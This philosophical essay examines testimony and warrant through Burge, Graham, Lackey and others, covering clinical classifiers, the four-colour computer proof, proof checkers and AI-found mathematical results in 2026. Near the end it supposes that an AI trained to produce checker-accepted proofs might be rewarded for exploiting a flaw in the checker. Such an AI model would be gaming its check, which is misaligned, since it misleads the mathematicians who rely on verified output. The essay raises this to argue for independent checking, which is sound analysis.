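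He later redrew the distinction. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, reports that by 2011 Burge counted a warrant as a justification if reasons were at work in it, whether or not the believer had access to them. A reason in this sense may be a premise in an inference, or a proposition such as 2 + 2 = 4 that anyone who understands it can see to be true. Suppose the clinician who reads "disease" on the classifier's screen reaches the diagnosis partly through the premise that the classifier is usually right, but could not bring this premise to mind if asked. The premise would not give the clinician a justification on the 1993 wording, but it could on the later wording if the clinician has warrant for it.

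The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* cautions against treating an entitlement as a kind of evidence. Evidence is something a believer has and uses, whereas people are entitled to trust their eyes because of facts about how vision works and how it developed, which most people know nothing about. A belief can also be warranted by both entitlement and evidence. For example, someone who accepts a friend's word may be entitled to do so and also have twenty years' experience of the friend's honesty.

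### Reliable in which conditions?

Burge requires entitlements to rest on reliable capacities. He starts from the idea that anything with a function can perform it well or badly, which Graham illustrates with a tick looking for blood. We can ask whether the tick found blood, whether it did as well as it could in the circumstances, and whether it reliably finds blood. A tick can meet the last two standards and still find no blood on a given day. Burge thinks our capacities for forming beliefs have the function of forming true ones. A person is entitled to a belief if the capacity that produced it was working normally on that occasion and is reliable overall. The belief may still be false, as when someone with good eyesight sees a convincing illusion.

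No capacity is reliable in all conditions, since even the best eyes fail in the dark. Many reliabilists would ask whether a capacity is reliable in the believer's current conditions, but Burge asks whether it is reliable in normal conditions. He says little about what these are. Graham takes them to be the conditions that explain how the capacity came to be what it is, much as we judge a heart by how it works in an animal. On this reading, normal conditions for understanding speech are those in which the human language faculty emerged and those in which the hearer learned to talk. They need not be the conditions that people most often meet now.

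So an entitlement can remain after reliability is lost. Suppose a traveller arrives in a town where, unknown to the traveller, everyone lies to strangers. The traveller understands speech as well as ever, using a capacity that is reliable in normal conditions. On Burge's account, the traveller is still entitled to believe what the townspeople say, as long as nothing suggests that conditions have changed. Graham applies the same reasoning to a brain in a vat, which only seems to take part in conversations but may still be entitled to believe what it seems to hear.

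The traveller gains almost no knowledge in this town. Most of what the townspeople say is false, and nobody can know a falsehood. If one of them absent-mindedly gives the correct directions to the station, the traveller's belief is warranted but true only by luck, as with the stopped clock. For Burge, such luck rules out knowledge but not entitlement.

Burge holds that beliefs like the traveller's are warranted, not merely excusable. He may be right about the traveller, but on this view a hearer can be entitled to believe a source that is unreliable here and now. The entitlement therefore doesn't show that the source is reliable, which is what anyone deciding whether to rely on it will want to know.

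### From an intelligible message to a true one

Burge wanted a deeper explanation of his principle than the fact that people mostly tell the truth, and he looked for it in the nature of reason itself. Graham compares this to Kant's project in ethics, because Kant took it for granted that some actions are wrong and looked to reason to explain why. Burge's argument is meant to be a priori, which means that its force does not come from sense experience, so it does not rely on data about how often speakers are right.

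Suppose a hearer understands someone to be saying that the bridge is closed. Burge argues that such a message could come only from something with beliefs and intentions, and that anything with beliefs and intentions must conform, at least roughly, to norms of reason. An intelligible message is therefore a prima facie sign of a rational source, one we may rely on unless something counts against it. The sign can be misleading. For example, if the wind happened to scrape the shape of a sentence into wet sand, a passer-by might think someone had written it.

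Burge then argues that a rational source is a prima facie source of truth. Rational beings form their beliefs through perception, memory and inference, and they correct their mistakes, so in normal conditions their beliefs are mostly true. He says they also would not make assertions about matters on which they are not competent. If intelligibility is a sign of reason and reason is a sign of truth, then intelligibility is a sign of truth, and a hearer may accept an intelligible message when nothing counts against it. The argument applies equally to a human being, a Martian or, in Graham's phrase, "an intelligent blob".

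Lying is a problem for this argument, as Burge himself pointed out. A car dealer who says that the brakes are sound may be rational and still be lying, because the lie will sell the car. Burge answered that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's personal interests. The dealer is rational in pursuing a sale but goes against this function, so he is not rational in every respect. Burge thinks that, unless we have some special reason to suspect otherwise, we may presume that a rational being is in no respect irrational, and therefore that speakers are sincere.

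Graham admits that for a long time he could not see why being rational should make anyone honest. He accepts the Acceptance Principle and, for the sake of argument, grants Burge's framework of functions and normal conditions, but he thinks the argument from reason fails, mainly at the step from rationality to honesty. Burge's considerations are all about belief. Two scientists competing for a prize have the same reason to believe the result of an experiment, even if it favours one of them. A wife who talks herself out of believing strong evidence of her husband's affair is in one way irrational, even if her life goes better as a result. Such cases show that reason has the function of presenting the truth to the reasoner, whatever the reasoner would like to be true, but they do not show that it has the function of presenting the truth to anyone else.

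Graham argues that assertions are actions, and that we choose actions for practical reasons. Someone who would enjoy a walk but takes a nap because they prefer it is not even slightly irrational. Someone who usually has good reason to be honest, but today has a better reason to lie, may not be irrational either. One could reply that assertions express beliefs, so whatever governs belief should also govern assertion. Graham finds this suggestive but unconvincing, because the decision to assert something is still a practical one. His objection looks right, since reasoning very well about other players' cards does not make a good poker player truthful about their own.

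Graham has two other doubts. The first is that reason might not reliably lead people to tell the truth, even if that were one of its functions. A rabbit's mechanism for detecting danger may send it running from harmless noises more often than from foxes, and still it keeps the rabbit alive. The second doubt concerns perception, since people learned much of what they tell one another by looking. An honest speaker whose beliefs about some subject are wrong half the time will pass on falsehoods half the time. Burge's argument would therefore need perception to be necessarily reliable in normal conditions. Burge believed this in the 1990s but had rejected it by 2003. He later called it a "complex and deep issue" whether a rational being can make up for unreliable perception by using reason to correct it.

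These doubts do not undermine the Acceptance Principle itself. Graham agrees that speakers are reliably sincere in normal conditions, but suspects that contingent facts about human beings explain why. Which explanation is right matters when we meet a new kind of source. If reason itself makes speakers truthful, we may presume that any rational source is truthful. But if people are truthful because, for example, a reputation for lying harms them, we would have to find out whether anything similar restrains the new source.

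### The chain behind the speaker

Suppose the clinician tells the patient, "You have the disease." The patient gains an entitlement by understanding and accepting the statement. The patient may also have other warrants, such as symptoms that fit the diagnosis or past experience of the clinician's good judgement. Burge calls all of these the hearer's "proprietary" warrants. The chain of sources behind the statement contains further warrants, including the clinician's and those of anyone the clinician relied on, such as a pathologist who examined a tissue sample. Burge calls the hearer's warrants and those in the chain, taken together, the extended body of warrant.

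The hearer's entitlement is "insufficient by itself to underwrite knowledge". Imagine two patients who hear the same words from the same clinician and have no other evidence. The clinician relies on a biopsy for the first patient and on a screen that has frozen on "disease" for the second, who happens to have the disease. Both patients have true beliefs and the same entitlement, but only the first knows. Burge treats the second as a Gettier case because the belief is true and warranted but the chain of sources behind it is faulty.

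Burge compares the role of the chain to that of memory. Someone who proved a theorem last year, and now remembers only the result, still knows the theorem because of the proof. Memory preserves the original support without adding any. Similarly, the patient will never see the pathologist's slides, but what the pathologist saw in them is part of the reason the patient's belief counts as knowledge. Unlike memory, conversation also gives the hearer a new warrant, even if the speaker had none. Burge at first required that someone in the chain know the fact, but later allowed for chains that are a good route to truth even though nobody in them knows the fact.

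Believing a speaker who knows does not always give the hearer knowledge. In Dretske's story, George knew that his wine was a Bordeaux, but the friend who believed him did not. Burge can attribute this to luck, as he does with other Gettier cases. Dretske's theory also explains the source of the luck, which is that George would have said the same thing after drinking a Chianti.

When the clinician has only the classifier's label to go on, whether the patient can know the diagnosis depends on whether the clinician can know it from the label. The patient is entitled to accept the diagnosis because a person stated it, but the clinician's repeating it does not make it more likely to be true.

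### A priori knowledge by hearsay

In 1993 Burge also claimed, much more surprisingly, that people can know some things a priori because someone told them. Graham gives the example of Sally, who knows a priori that 65,537 is a prime number and tells Rick. Burge's view implied that Rick knows it a priori too. Sally's warrant is mathematical, and Rick's own entitlement comes from understanding what she said, which Burge took to be an exercise of the intellect, not the senses. If Steve tells Rachel that housecats are smaller than koalas, her own entitlement is also a priori, but her knowledge is empirical because it depends on Steve's, which came from experience. Burge thought most of us once knew the Pythagorean theorem a priori on someone else's word.

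Rick had to hear Sally, but Burge replied that hearing her words only triggered his understanding of them. Many students need a diagram to follow a proof in geometry, and nobody concludes from this that geometry is an empirical subject. We must also remember the premises of a long argument while we work through it, but our memory of them is not one of the reasons for the conclusion. Burge also imagined creatures whose assertions go directly into one another's minds. They could be warranted in relying on what they understood without any help from the senses, and he thought that our own warrant might be more like theirs than it appears. He limited the claim to messages that a hearer can understand without looking around. It covers "Cats are smaller than elephants" but not "that is brand new", because the hearer has to see what the speaker is pointing at.

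Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, described Burge as taking the a priori view of testimony in "a dramatic new direction". They attacked his comparison with memory, arguing that memory reconstructs what we once believed instead of simply storing it. If so, even deductive reasoning depends partly on experience.

Anna-Sara Malmgren argued in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* (2006) that hearing does more than trigger understanding. She took Burge to assume that a perception can support a belief only if both are about the same things. On this assumption, Rick's hearing could not support his belief, because he hears sounds and his belief is about what someone has asserted. Malmgren pointed out that the assumption is false. Someone who sees a light on in a professor's office and concludes that the professor is in has a belief that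 rests on sight, even without seeing the professor. She also argued that we believe someone has made an assertion because we believe a particular speaker made it, and that only the senses can tell us who that speaker was.

Graham thinks that neither argument refutes Burge. Burge never stated the assumption that Malmgren attributed to him, and he relied on analogies he would not have needed if he had held it. Burge could also say that Rick uses his understanding to learn that someone has asserted that 65,537 is prime, and his sight to learn that the speaker was Sally, without having to infer either from the other.

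By 2011 Burge had changed his mind and thought that perception is part of the ability to understand other people. Human beings reliably understand what others say only because they reliably recognise words by ear or by eye. Perception therefore contributes to the warrant, which makes the warrant empirical, though in his words "barely empirical". He also now saw how understanding speech differs from two cases he had once treated as parallel, learning from a diagram and remembering. A student may misperceive a diagram and still come to understand why the theorem is true, but a hearer cannot learn from a speaker without getting something right about what the speaker said. Memory preserves a thought that was already there, whereas a hearer has to take in a new event. The creatures that communicate without their senses might well have an a priori warrant, but we do not communicate as they do.

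In the postscript to his 1993 paper, Burge wrote that he had never been comfortable with the thesis, which he called "clearly counter-intuitive". He had kept it because none of the objections seemed to show what was wrong. He had noticed that a hearer can keep a warrant even after misperceiving an utterance, and had concluded that the warrant does not depend on perception. He later realised that the warrant survives such slips only because of a general presumption that perception is reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no critic found this specific mistake. Begby, reviewing Burge's 2013 collection *Cognition through Understanding*, finds it peculiar that Burge presented the decisive point as new, when Malmgren had already explored it in detail. The two assessments are compatible, since Malmgren could have been right that perception supports the belief without having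 found the step that misled Burge.

Burge kept the Acceptance Principle and the view that it has an a priori basis in the nature of reason. He also still held that the hearer's basic warrant is an entitlement that involves no inference. Rick's warrant is now partly empirical because he has to hear Sally, but he still does not need evidence that she is honest.

### Why a clock does not tell anyone the time

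In *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory*, his reply to Christensen and Kornblith, Burge (1997) distinguished speakers from instruments. He denied that understanding what a clock shows gives people the entitlement they have with speakers, even though they naturally say that a clock tells them the time. We "are not entitled to understand its outputs as intelligible acts of assertion", he wrote, or as any other expression of reason. The entitlement to accept what people say depends on a connection between assertion, reason and truth that is absent with a clock. Hearers can have this entitlement without having worked out the connection.

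The first step in the argument for the Acceptance Principle, from an intelligible message to a rational source, fails for the clock. Its maker was rational and chose numerals that people could read, but may have died a century ago and is not asserting that it is now half past four. If a friend looks at the clock and says, "It's half past four," a hearer has an entitlement to believe the friend that does not extend to the clock, even though the friend knows nothing about the time except what the clock shows.

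Burge later changed his mind about whether a hearer's warrant is a priori, but this does not affect his distinction between speakers and other sources. That distinction depends on the connection between assertion, reason and truth, which he continued to accept. An intelligent blob would count as a speaker, so the distinction is not between human beings and everything else. Whether a machine that answers in sentences could also count would depend on whether it reasons and asserts.

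The classifier that labels scans seems to be like the clock. Its designers chose the word "disease" for one of its outputs, but none of them has examined this patient's scan or asserted anything about it. A clinician who believes the label therefore cannot appeal to the Acceptance Principle and needs some other warrant. That warrant could come in part from what people have said about the classifier. If the hospital's testing team reports that 98% of the classifier's positive labels are correct for patients like this one, the clinician is entitled to accept the report as an ordinary assertion, unless there are stronger reasons not to. The clinician can then infer from the report and the label that the patient very probably has the disease. In Burge's terms, the clinician has a justification for this conclusion and holds one of its premises by entitlement.

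A clinician who has used the classifier for years may no longer reason like this, and may simply see the label and believe it, as most people do with clocks. Burge's general account of warrant might cover this habit if reading the labels has become a competence with its own normal conditions, those of the hospital where the clinician learned it. This would extend his view, because his own examples are more basic capacities, such as sight, memory and understanding speech.

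It would have the uncomfortable consequence that the clinician could be entitled to believe diagnoses that are more likely to be false than true. Suppose the clinician learns to read the labels at the hospital with 50% prevalence, then moves to the one with 2%, where slightly more than half of the positive labels are wrong, and nobody mentions the difference. Like the traveller among liars, the clinician would remain entitled to believe each positive label until a colleague mentioned how rare the disease is there.

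## Knowing a theorem from a computer

Burge thought that some computers, unlike clocks, do their users' reasoning for them, and that users may rely on them without testing them first. His example was the program used to prove the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with about 1,200 hours of computer time, and nobody has found a proof that people could check without a machine. Dretske's theory does not cover this case because it leaves out mathematical theorems.

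### What the program tested

The program tested whether certain small arrangements of countries could occur in a smallest counterexample. Philosophers often say instead that it coloured 1,834 maps. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, describe it as verifying that each of 1,834 graphs was four-colourable, where a graph has a point for each country and a line for each shared border. That alone would not prove that other maps are four-colourable.

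Suppose some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map, so that four colours are enough for every smaller one. If it contained a country with only three neighbours, we could merge that country into a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving one for it, so the original map would need only four. This contradiction shows that the smallest counterexample contains no such country. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible when an argument of this kind rules it out.

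A country with four neighbours takes one more step, because the neighbours may use all four colours. Suppose they are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around it. We can swap red and green throughout the connected patch of red and green countries that contains the red neighbour. This frees red, unless the patch also contains the green neighbour. If it does, it cuts off the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so a similar swap of blue and yellow, starting from the blue neighbour, frees blue.

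Alfred Kempe used such swaps in 1879. He knew that every map contains a country with at most five neighbours and thought he could rule out all of these countries, but his argument failed for those with five. According to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021), his proof and another by Peter Tait each stood for 11 years before anyone noticed its mistake.

Appel and Haken replaced the country with five neighbours by a long list of larger arrangements, called configurations. They had to show that any smallest counterexample contains at least one configuration on the list, and that every configuration on the list is reducible. The program checked reducibility. In *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, Cook (2026) gives the usual figure of 1,834 configurations, but the list kept changing. In his history of the proof, Robin Wilson counts 1,936 in the version that Appel and Haken circulated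 in 1976, 1,482 in the published version and 1,405 later.

For each configuration, the program considered the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it. A ring of 14 countries, the largest Appel and Haken used, has 199,291 colourings, if those that differ only in which colour is which count as one. The program marked the colourings that extend inward to the whole configuration, then those that swaps can always turn into a marked one, and repeated the second step until it could mark no more. If it had marked every colouring, the configuration was reducible. According to *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009), about a third of the configurations needed a different test, which replaces the configuration with something smaller so that fewer colourings of the ring can arise. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for one difficult configuration by hand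 would take someone working 40 hours a week about five years.

Appel and Haken did the first job by hand, applying 487 rules to about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries. Appel's daughter Laurel found about 800 mistakes, most of them typographical, in 700 pages of working. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1994), in *The Four-Colour Theorem*, found the part done by hand more disturbing than the part done by computer, because as far as they knew nobody had made a complete independent check of it. They gave up trying to read it and constructed their own proof, with 633 configurations, in which a computer could check both parts.

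### An empirical premise

According to Secco and Pereira's *Proofs Versus Experiments* (2017), Appel recalled that the audience at an early talk on the proof split by age. He said people over forty could not be convinced by a computer's proof, while those under forty could not be convinced by 700 pages of hand calculation.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko turned the older listeners' worry into an argument. He held that a traditional proof convinces people, and that they can write it in a formal language and survey it. By "survey" he sometimes meant taking in the whole proof and sometimes checking it step by step. Nobody lives long enough to check the four-colour proof step by step. Anyone who believes the theorem must therefore rely on a further premise, which Duede and Davey put as "Carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims." People can learn this only from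 experience with computers. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians do know the theorem, but empirically, as physicists know the result of an experiment. He thought it was the first mathematical proposition known in this way.

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A proof too long for anyone to follow is still a proof in the old sense if its steps are correct. Swart (1980) argued that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them. Neither reply refutes Tymoczko's main point, because he was asking how people know the theorem. Showing that the steps are correct or that the theorem is a priori doesn't settle that.

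Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker had a better reply. They accepted the empirical element but denied that it was new, since calculation has always depended on whoever or whatever does the calculating. The history of the proof supports them, because many mistakes turned up in the part done by humans. A mathematician who needs evidence that a program is reliable would seem to need the same kind of evidence about a colleague's calculations, or about their own from last week. Tymoczko would then have to say that many long proofs give only empirical knowledge, or explain why relying on a machine requires a premise that relying on a person does not.

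### Memory and the thermometer

Burge held that neither needs it. In a lecture published in 1998 as *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*, he compared the program to memory. Duede and Davey explain the comparison with a mathematician who wonders, halfway through a proof, whether she has already proved a lemma, a minor result on the way to a larger one. She remembers that she has, and carries on. She has not experimented on her brain, and she did not have to test her memory first. She infers the theorem from the reasoning she remembers, not from the fact that she remembers it. Otherwise, mathematical papers would have to include claims about their authors' memories.

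Burge calls memory a rational resource, and he thinks we may trust such resources unless something counts against them. Eyesight is also a rational resource when someone uses it to read a proof. A thermometer is only an empirical resource, because someone who trusts it is doing more than reasoning.

On this view the four-colour program is like memory. It did what Appel and Haken would have done with enough time and patience, so they could infer the theorem from the reasoning it had carried out for them, without Tymoczko's premise. They would have lost their warrant if they had learned that the computer had been malfunctioning, but this does not make the warrant empirical. Graham explains that, on Burge's conception, an a priori warrant can be fallible, and empirical evidence that a capacity is not working normally can defeat it.

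Appel and Haken did test their program. Duede and Davey answer that the tests showed only that the machine could do Appel and Haken's reasoning for them, and that this reasoning was still the ground for the theorem. Tymoczko, by contrast, holds that a user is not entitled to believe the theorem without evidence that the program is reliable.

Burge later gave up the claim that a hearer's warrant can be a priori, because people have to hear or read words to understand one another. Graham does not discuss computer proofs when explaining this change, but the reason seems to apply to them. Someone who learns from a print-out that configuration 734 is reducible has to read the print-out correctly, since nothing else they know supports the result. The comparison with memory also looks weaker, since nobody knew this until the program tested the configuration. By Burge's later standard, Appel and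 Haken's warrant was at least slightly empirical.

The empirical element comes from reading the output. It is also present when a mathematician looks up a lemma in her own notes and takes it on trust, so it does not show that Tymoczko was right. Users still do not need the premise that the program is reliable, just as even after Burge's change of mind hearers do not need to collect evidence that speakers are honest. Users may rely on a program that does their reasoning for them without first establishing that it is reliable, and this part of Burge's reply still stands.

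### Reasoning that people could follow

Duede and Davey accept Burge's reply but point out how much it depends on the kind of program. Appel and Haken understood what their program was doing, and in principle could have said at any moment which configuration it was checking and how far the test had got. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent. They are mistaken about what the program tested, but this does not affect their point, because the test for reducibility was also a routine that mathematicians had devised and understood.

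Duede and Davey borrow two terms from Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) to say what transparency requires. A system is algorithmically transparent to the extent that people know and understand the procedures that govern it. It is structurally transparent to the extent that they can see how its code carries out those procedures. The four-colour program was transparent in both ways, even though nobody could follow the whole run. Creel adds a third kind of transparency, which concerns the program's run on particular hardware and data. Duede and Davey do not require this kind. They think that users who understand the algorithm and the code may trust the run until they have reason to suspect a fault.

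A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which training adjusts to fit examples. The training procedure is transparent, and students often write one as an exercise. But the trained network is usually transparent in neither of Creel's first two senses. Anyone with access can print out the weights, but this doesn't reveal the procedure by which the network turns an input into an answer.

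Duede and Davey imagine a network that has learned to tell four-colourable graphs from others and has made no mistakes on test graphs. To fit the real proof, we can suppose instead that the network has learned to recognise reducible configurations, and that it labels every configuration on Appel and Haken's list "reducible". By Duede and Davey's argument, mathematicians would have strong inductive support for the theorem but no a priori warrant, because they could not regard the network as having done their reasoning for them. People would trust the network because of its record, as they do the thermometer.

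The inductive support would also have to be very strong, because the proof needs every label to be right. If the network is right about 99.9% of configurations and its errors are independent, the chance that all 1,834 labels are right is only about 16%. For that chance to reach 95%, the error rate would have to be below about 1 in 36,000. Showing that the error rate is this low, with 95% confidence, would take more than 100,000 test cases without a mistake.

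Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, makes a similar distinction. He concedes that we have to take the four-colour proof "at least somewhat on faith", but denies that this makes mathematics empirical. Extensive calculations had suggested that the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved conjecture about prime numbers, was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. Those calculations were still mathematics, and Burge allows that inductive support from mathematical premises can be a priori. A network's test record describes how a machine has behaved, so the support it gives is empirical as well as inductive.

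Burge considered a similar human source, a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can understand. If the genius has a good enough record, others have inductive warrant for believing the results, but not the kind of warrant that Appel and Haken had. Duede and Davey go further and say that this would not amount to mathematical knowledge. If they mean that nobody could know the theorems on the genius's word, this seems too strong. Most people who know that Fermat's last theorem is true could not follow its proof, and they would understand a number theorist's explanation no better than the genius's. Yet on Burge's account they can know the theorem from someone who does understand the proof. The genius presumably has a proof, even if nobody else can follow it. A network that only outputs labels may have nothing like a proof to support them, in which case its users have no knowledge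 to take over from it.

### A transparent checker for an opaque source

A user does not always have to trust the opaque system. Duede and Davey discuss cap sets, which are collections of points in a grid with three positions along each axis, with no three points on a line. In 2023 researchers used a language model to write and rewrite short programs, and one program produced a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Mathematicians checked the set without needing to know how the model came up with the program. They know the result a priori from their own checking, not just because the computer output it.

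Other proofs are too long for people to check. Duede and Davey suppose that an opaque system writes such a proof in a formal language, and that a second program, a proof checker, tests whether it starts from accepted axioms and whether each step follows a rule. The checker can be transparent. At any moment a person could say, in principle, what it is doing, such as testing whether inference 15,435 correctly uses modus ponens, the rule that leads from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". If the checker finds no error, its users know a priori that the proof is correct and therefore that the theorem is true. This knowledge depends on the checker, so nobody needs to understand how the opaque system found the proof. If that system reports that there is a proof but cannot produce it, the users have only inductive support for the theorem.

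Appel and Haken's work had already separated finding configurations from checking them in this way. As they developed their list of configurations, their program began to combine the tricks they had given it into strategies they had not expected, some cleverer than their own. They could use these strategies because they could test separately whether each configuration was reducible. In 2004 Georges Gonthier used the proof checker Coq to verify a formal proof of the theorem, about 60,000 lines long and based on the approach of Robertson and colleagues.

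A checker establishes that a formal proof proves a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians take it to mean. Gonthier first had to define "map" and "four-colourable" formally. If he had defined a shared border so narrowly that no two countries ever had one, the theorem would have been trivially true, and Coq would have correctly accepted a proof of it. If he had counted countries that meet only at a corner as neighbours, the statement would have been false, since a pie cut into ten slices would need ten colours, and a sound checker would have accepted no proof of it. So the dangerous errors are those that make the theorem too easy, and people have to find them by reading the definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. If an opaque system has written the statement as well as the proof, and nobody has read the statement, the system's users don't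 know which theorem has been proved.

The checker may also contain an error. Duede and Davey imagine one that is completely transparent, but Coq and Lean, the two best-known checkers, are large programs. Each has a small core, called the kernel, which must accept every step, so users can focus their scrutiny there. *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) called for a four-colour program that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and suggested that a checker could verify this second proof. That checker would then have to be trusted or checked in turn, and so on, until one reached a program simple enough to check by reading.

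On Burge's account, users may rely on the kernel as long as they have no reason to doubt it, but an opaque source of proofs may give them a reason. A mathematician who formalises a proof usually has an informal argument already, so a flaw in the checker will mislead them only if that argument is wrong too. A system trained to produce proofs that a checker accepts may have no such argument behind its output, and if the checker has a flaw, training could reward the system for exploiting it. Users can protect themselves by running the proof through a second, independently written checker. This is a good precaution, but the confidence it adds comes from evidence about how programs behave, which is the kind of evidence Tymoczko thought mathematicians needed.

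### Three results from 2026

In 2026 AI systems settled several famous problems, and people's grounds for believing the results differ. By July a counterexample found with Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that a map defined by polynomials can also be reversed by polynomials if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. A reader can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and showing that polynomials cannot reverse the map, for instance by finding two points that it sends to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that month, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that this one is extremely quick to verify, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely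 to find it. Readers who do the algebra rely on nobody else, as with the cap set, while the rest rely on Tao and others who have done it, and how Fable works does not matter in either case.

In May an internal model at OpenAI, another AI company, disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, The Decoder's report that month, said that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Most readers rely on those nine people. This is ordinary testimony, and the Acceptance Principle covers it. It is a good route to knowledge because the nine followed the reasoning themselves, so their readers do not depend on the model's record. Readers do depend on human checking, which missed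 Kempe's error for 11 years, though nine specialists looking for mistakes are a better safeguard than a journal's usual one or two referees.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis comes closest to the case that Duede and Davey imagined. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. According to the hypothesis, any method for solving this problem needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In late October OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, together with a proof that Lean had checked. At first, readers who had not worked through the argument could rely on Lean's kernel and on whoever had read the formal statement. That statement has to define a step carefully, because a definition that allowed arithmetic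 on numbers of any size in a single step would make 3-SAT easy for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month, in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. Readers could then rely on people who understood a proof, or study one of the simpler proofs themselves.

Mathematicians may be dissatisfied with a theorem even after it has passed a checker. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The mathematician Ian Stewart had made a similar complaint about Appel and Haken's proof. In a passage that Wilson quotes, he wrote that the answer appears as "a kind of monstrous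 coincidence", because the proof gives no reason why a list of reducible configurations should exist. Stewart did not dispute that four colours are enough. Someone who knows only that Lean accepted the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also lacks an explanation of why the hypothesis fails, and the simpler proofs may help them to see why.

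## Instruments and speakers compared, 1995 to 2019

A doctor who tells a patient what a scan shows usually knows it, but the classifier has no beliefs and so knows nothing. If people can learn from a source only what the source knows, a clinician cannot learn a diagnosis from the classifier in the way that a patient learns one from a doctor.

Graham and Bachman discuss this idea as two principles about speakers. The sufficiency principle is that if a speaker knows something and a hearer believes the speaker, the hearer comes to know it too, or is at least in a position to. The necessity principle is that a hearer cannot come to know something by believing a speaker who does not know it. They compare the hearer to a customer who cannot pay a bar bill. A friend with money can pay it, but a friend who is also broke cannot.

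Michael Dummett held that the first person in a chain of testimony must know the fact, or nobody further along can know it from them. Burge wrote in 1993 that people who get a belief from others in the normal way acquire knowledge if the others have it. Philosophers who accept these principles usually add conditions, such as that the speaker is sincere and the hearer has no reason for doubt. Both principles are plausible, since most of what we learn from people is what those people know, but they may be plausible only because speakers who know things are usually reliable. The counterexamples try to describe speakers who have knowledge without reliability, or the reverse.

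### Teachers who do not believe their lessons

Jennifer Lackey described a counterexample to the necessity principle in 1999. In her example, Mrs Smith is a devout creationist who teaches at a Catholic primary school. The school requires its teachers to cover evolution and keep their views to themselves, so she studies reliable books and prepares accurate notes. Her pupils believe what she tells them. Lackey thinks they come to know it even though Mrs Smith, who doesn't believe it, can't know it herself, since knowing something requires believing it.

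A defender can reply that the biologists her books draw on know it, so the knowledge has only passed through someone who lacks it. Graham changed the story to meet this reply. In his version Mr Jones, also a creationist, has mastered the study of fossils to teach it. On a field trip he finds a fossil, works out that it comes from an extinct creature, and tells his pupils that the creature lived on that spot millions of years ago. He does not believe this, because he thinks the earth is much younger. But he takes his duty to teach the subject seriously, and would not easily have said it if it were false. If anyone knows that the creature lived there, the children are the first to know it.

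Some defenders weaken the principle so that the speaker only has to be in a position to know. Mr Jones meets this condition, since he has all the evidence he needs and merely fails to form the belief. The weaker principle would not help with a classifier, which is never in a position to know anything. Burge replied in 2013 that the knowledge behind the children's belief is divided among people in the chain. Palaeontologists know what fossils of this kind show, and Mr Jones knows what evolutionary theory implies about the one in his hand. For this reason, Burge came to allow that nobody in the chain need know the fact itself.

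Shieber's *Toward a Truly Social Epistemology* discusses a much larger chain, which Gaspard de Prony organised to calculate eighteen volumes of mathematical tables for the French government. A few mathematicians chose formulas that many people could work on at once. Seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics turned these into numbers, and sixty to eighty others did the sums, using only addition and subtraction. Nine in ten of those doing the sums knew no other arithmetic, yet they usually made fewer mistakes than colleagues who knew more. Shieber concludes that expertise can belong to a network even when most of its members lack it, and that the members may not know what makes the network reliable.

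Burge's reply fits the tables well. The mathematicians knew that the formulas were right and the workers knew that their sums were right, and together these establish the value of a logarithm. The classifier also has a chain of knowledge behind it, since the specialists who labelled the training scans mostly knew what was wrong with those patients, and the engineers know how they trained the program. But this does not establish that the present patient has the disease, because nobody knows the rule that leads from the scan to the label. In the fossil case, palaeontologists supplied the corresponding knowledge. If testers have found that the classifier's labels are usually right, the chain includes that knowledge too, but it concerns the classifier's record rather than this patient.

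Some machines only relay what people know. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, quote Elizabeth Fricker, a leading defender of the necessity principle, on automated airport announcements. Fricker thinks a traveller who learns that a machine produced the voice still has the same basis for believing the departure time, because the announcement "relays what is known". Airline staff know when the plane leaves, whereas nobody at the hospital knows the classifier's diagnosis until someone has checked it.

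### A liar who is nearly always right

Lackey also described a speaker whose reports are reliable even though her beliefs are false. A brain injury makes Bertha lie about the wild animals she sees. A surgeon who cannot repair the damage adds a second fault, which makes her misidentify the animals so that the two faults cancel out. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and lies by saying that it was a deer. Henry knows nothing of this and believes her when she says that there is a deer nearby. Lackey and Graham both think that he then knows there is one, because Bertha would not easily have said so if there had been no deer. Burge's reply is hard to apply here, since nobody in the chain before Henry knows about the deer.

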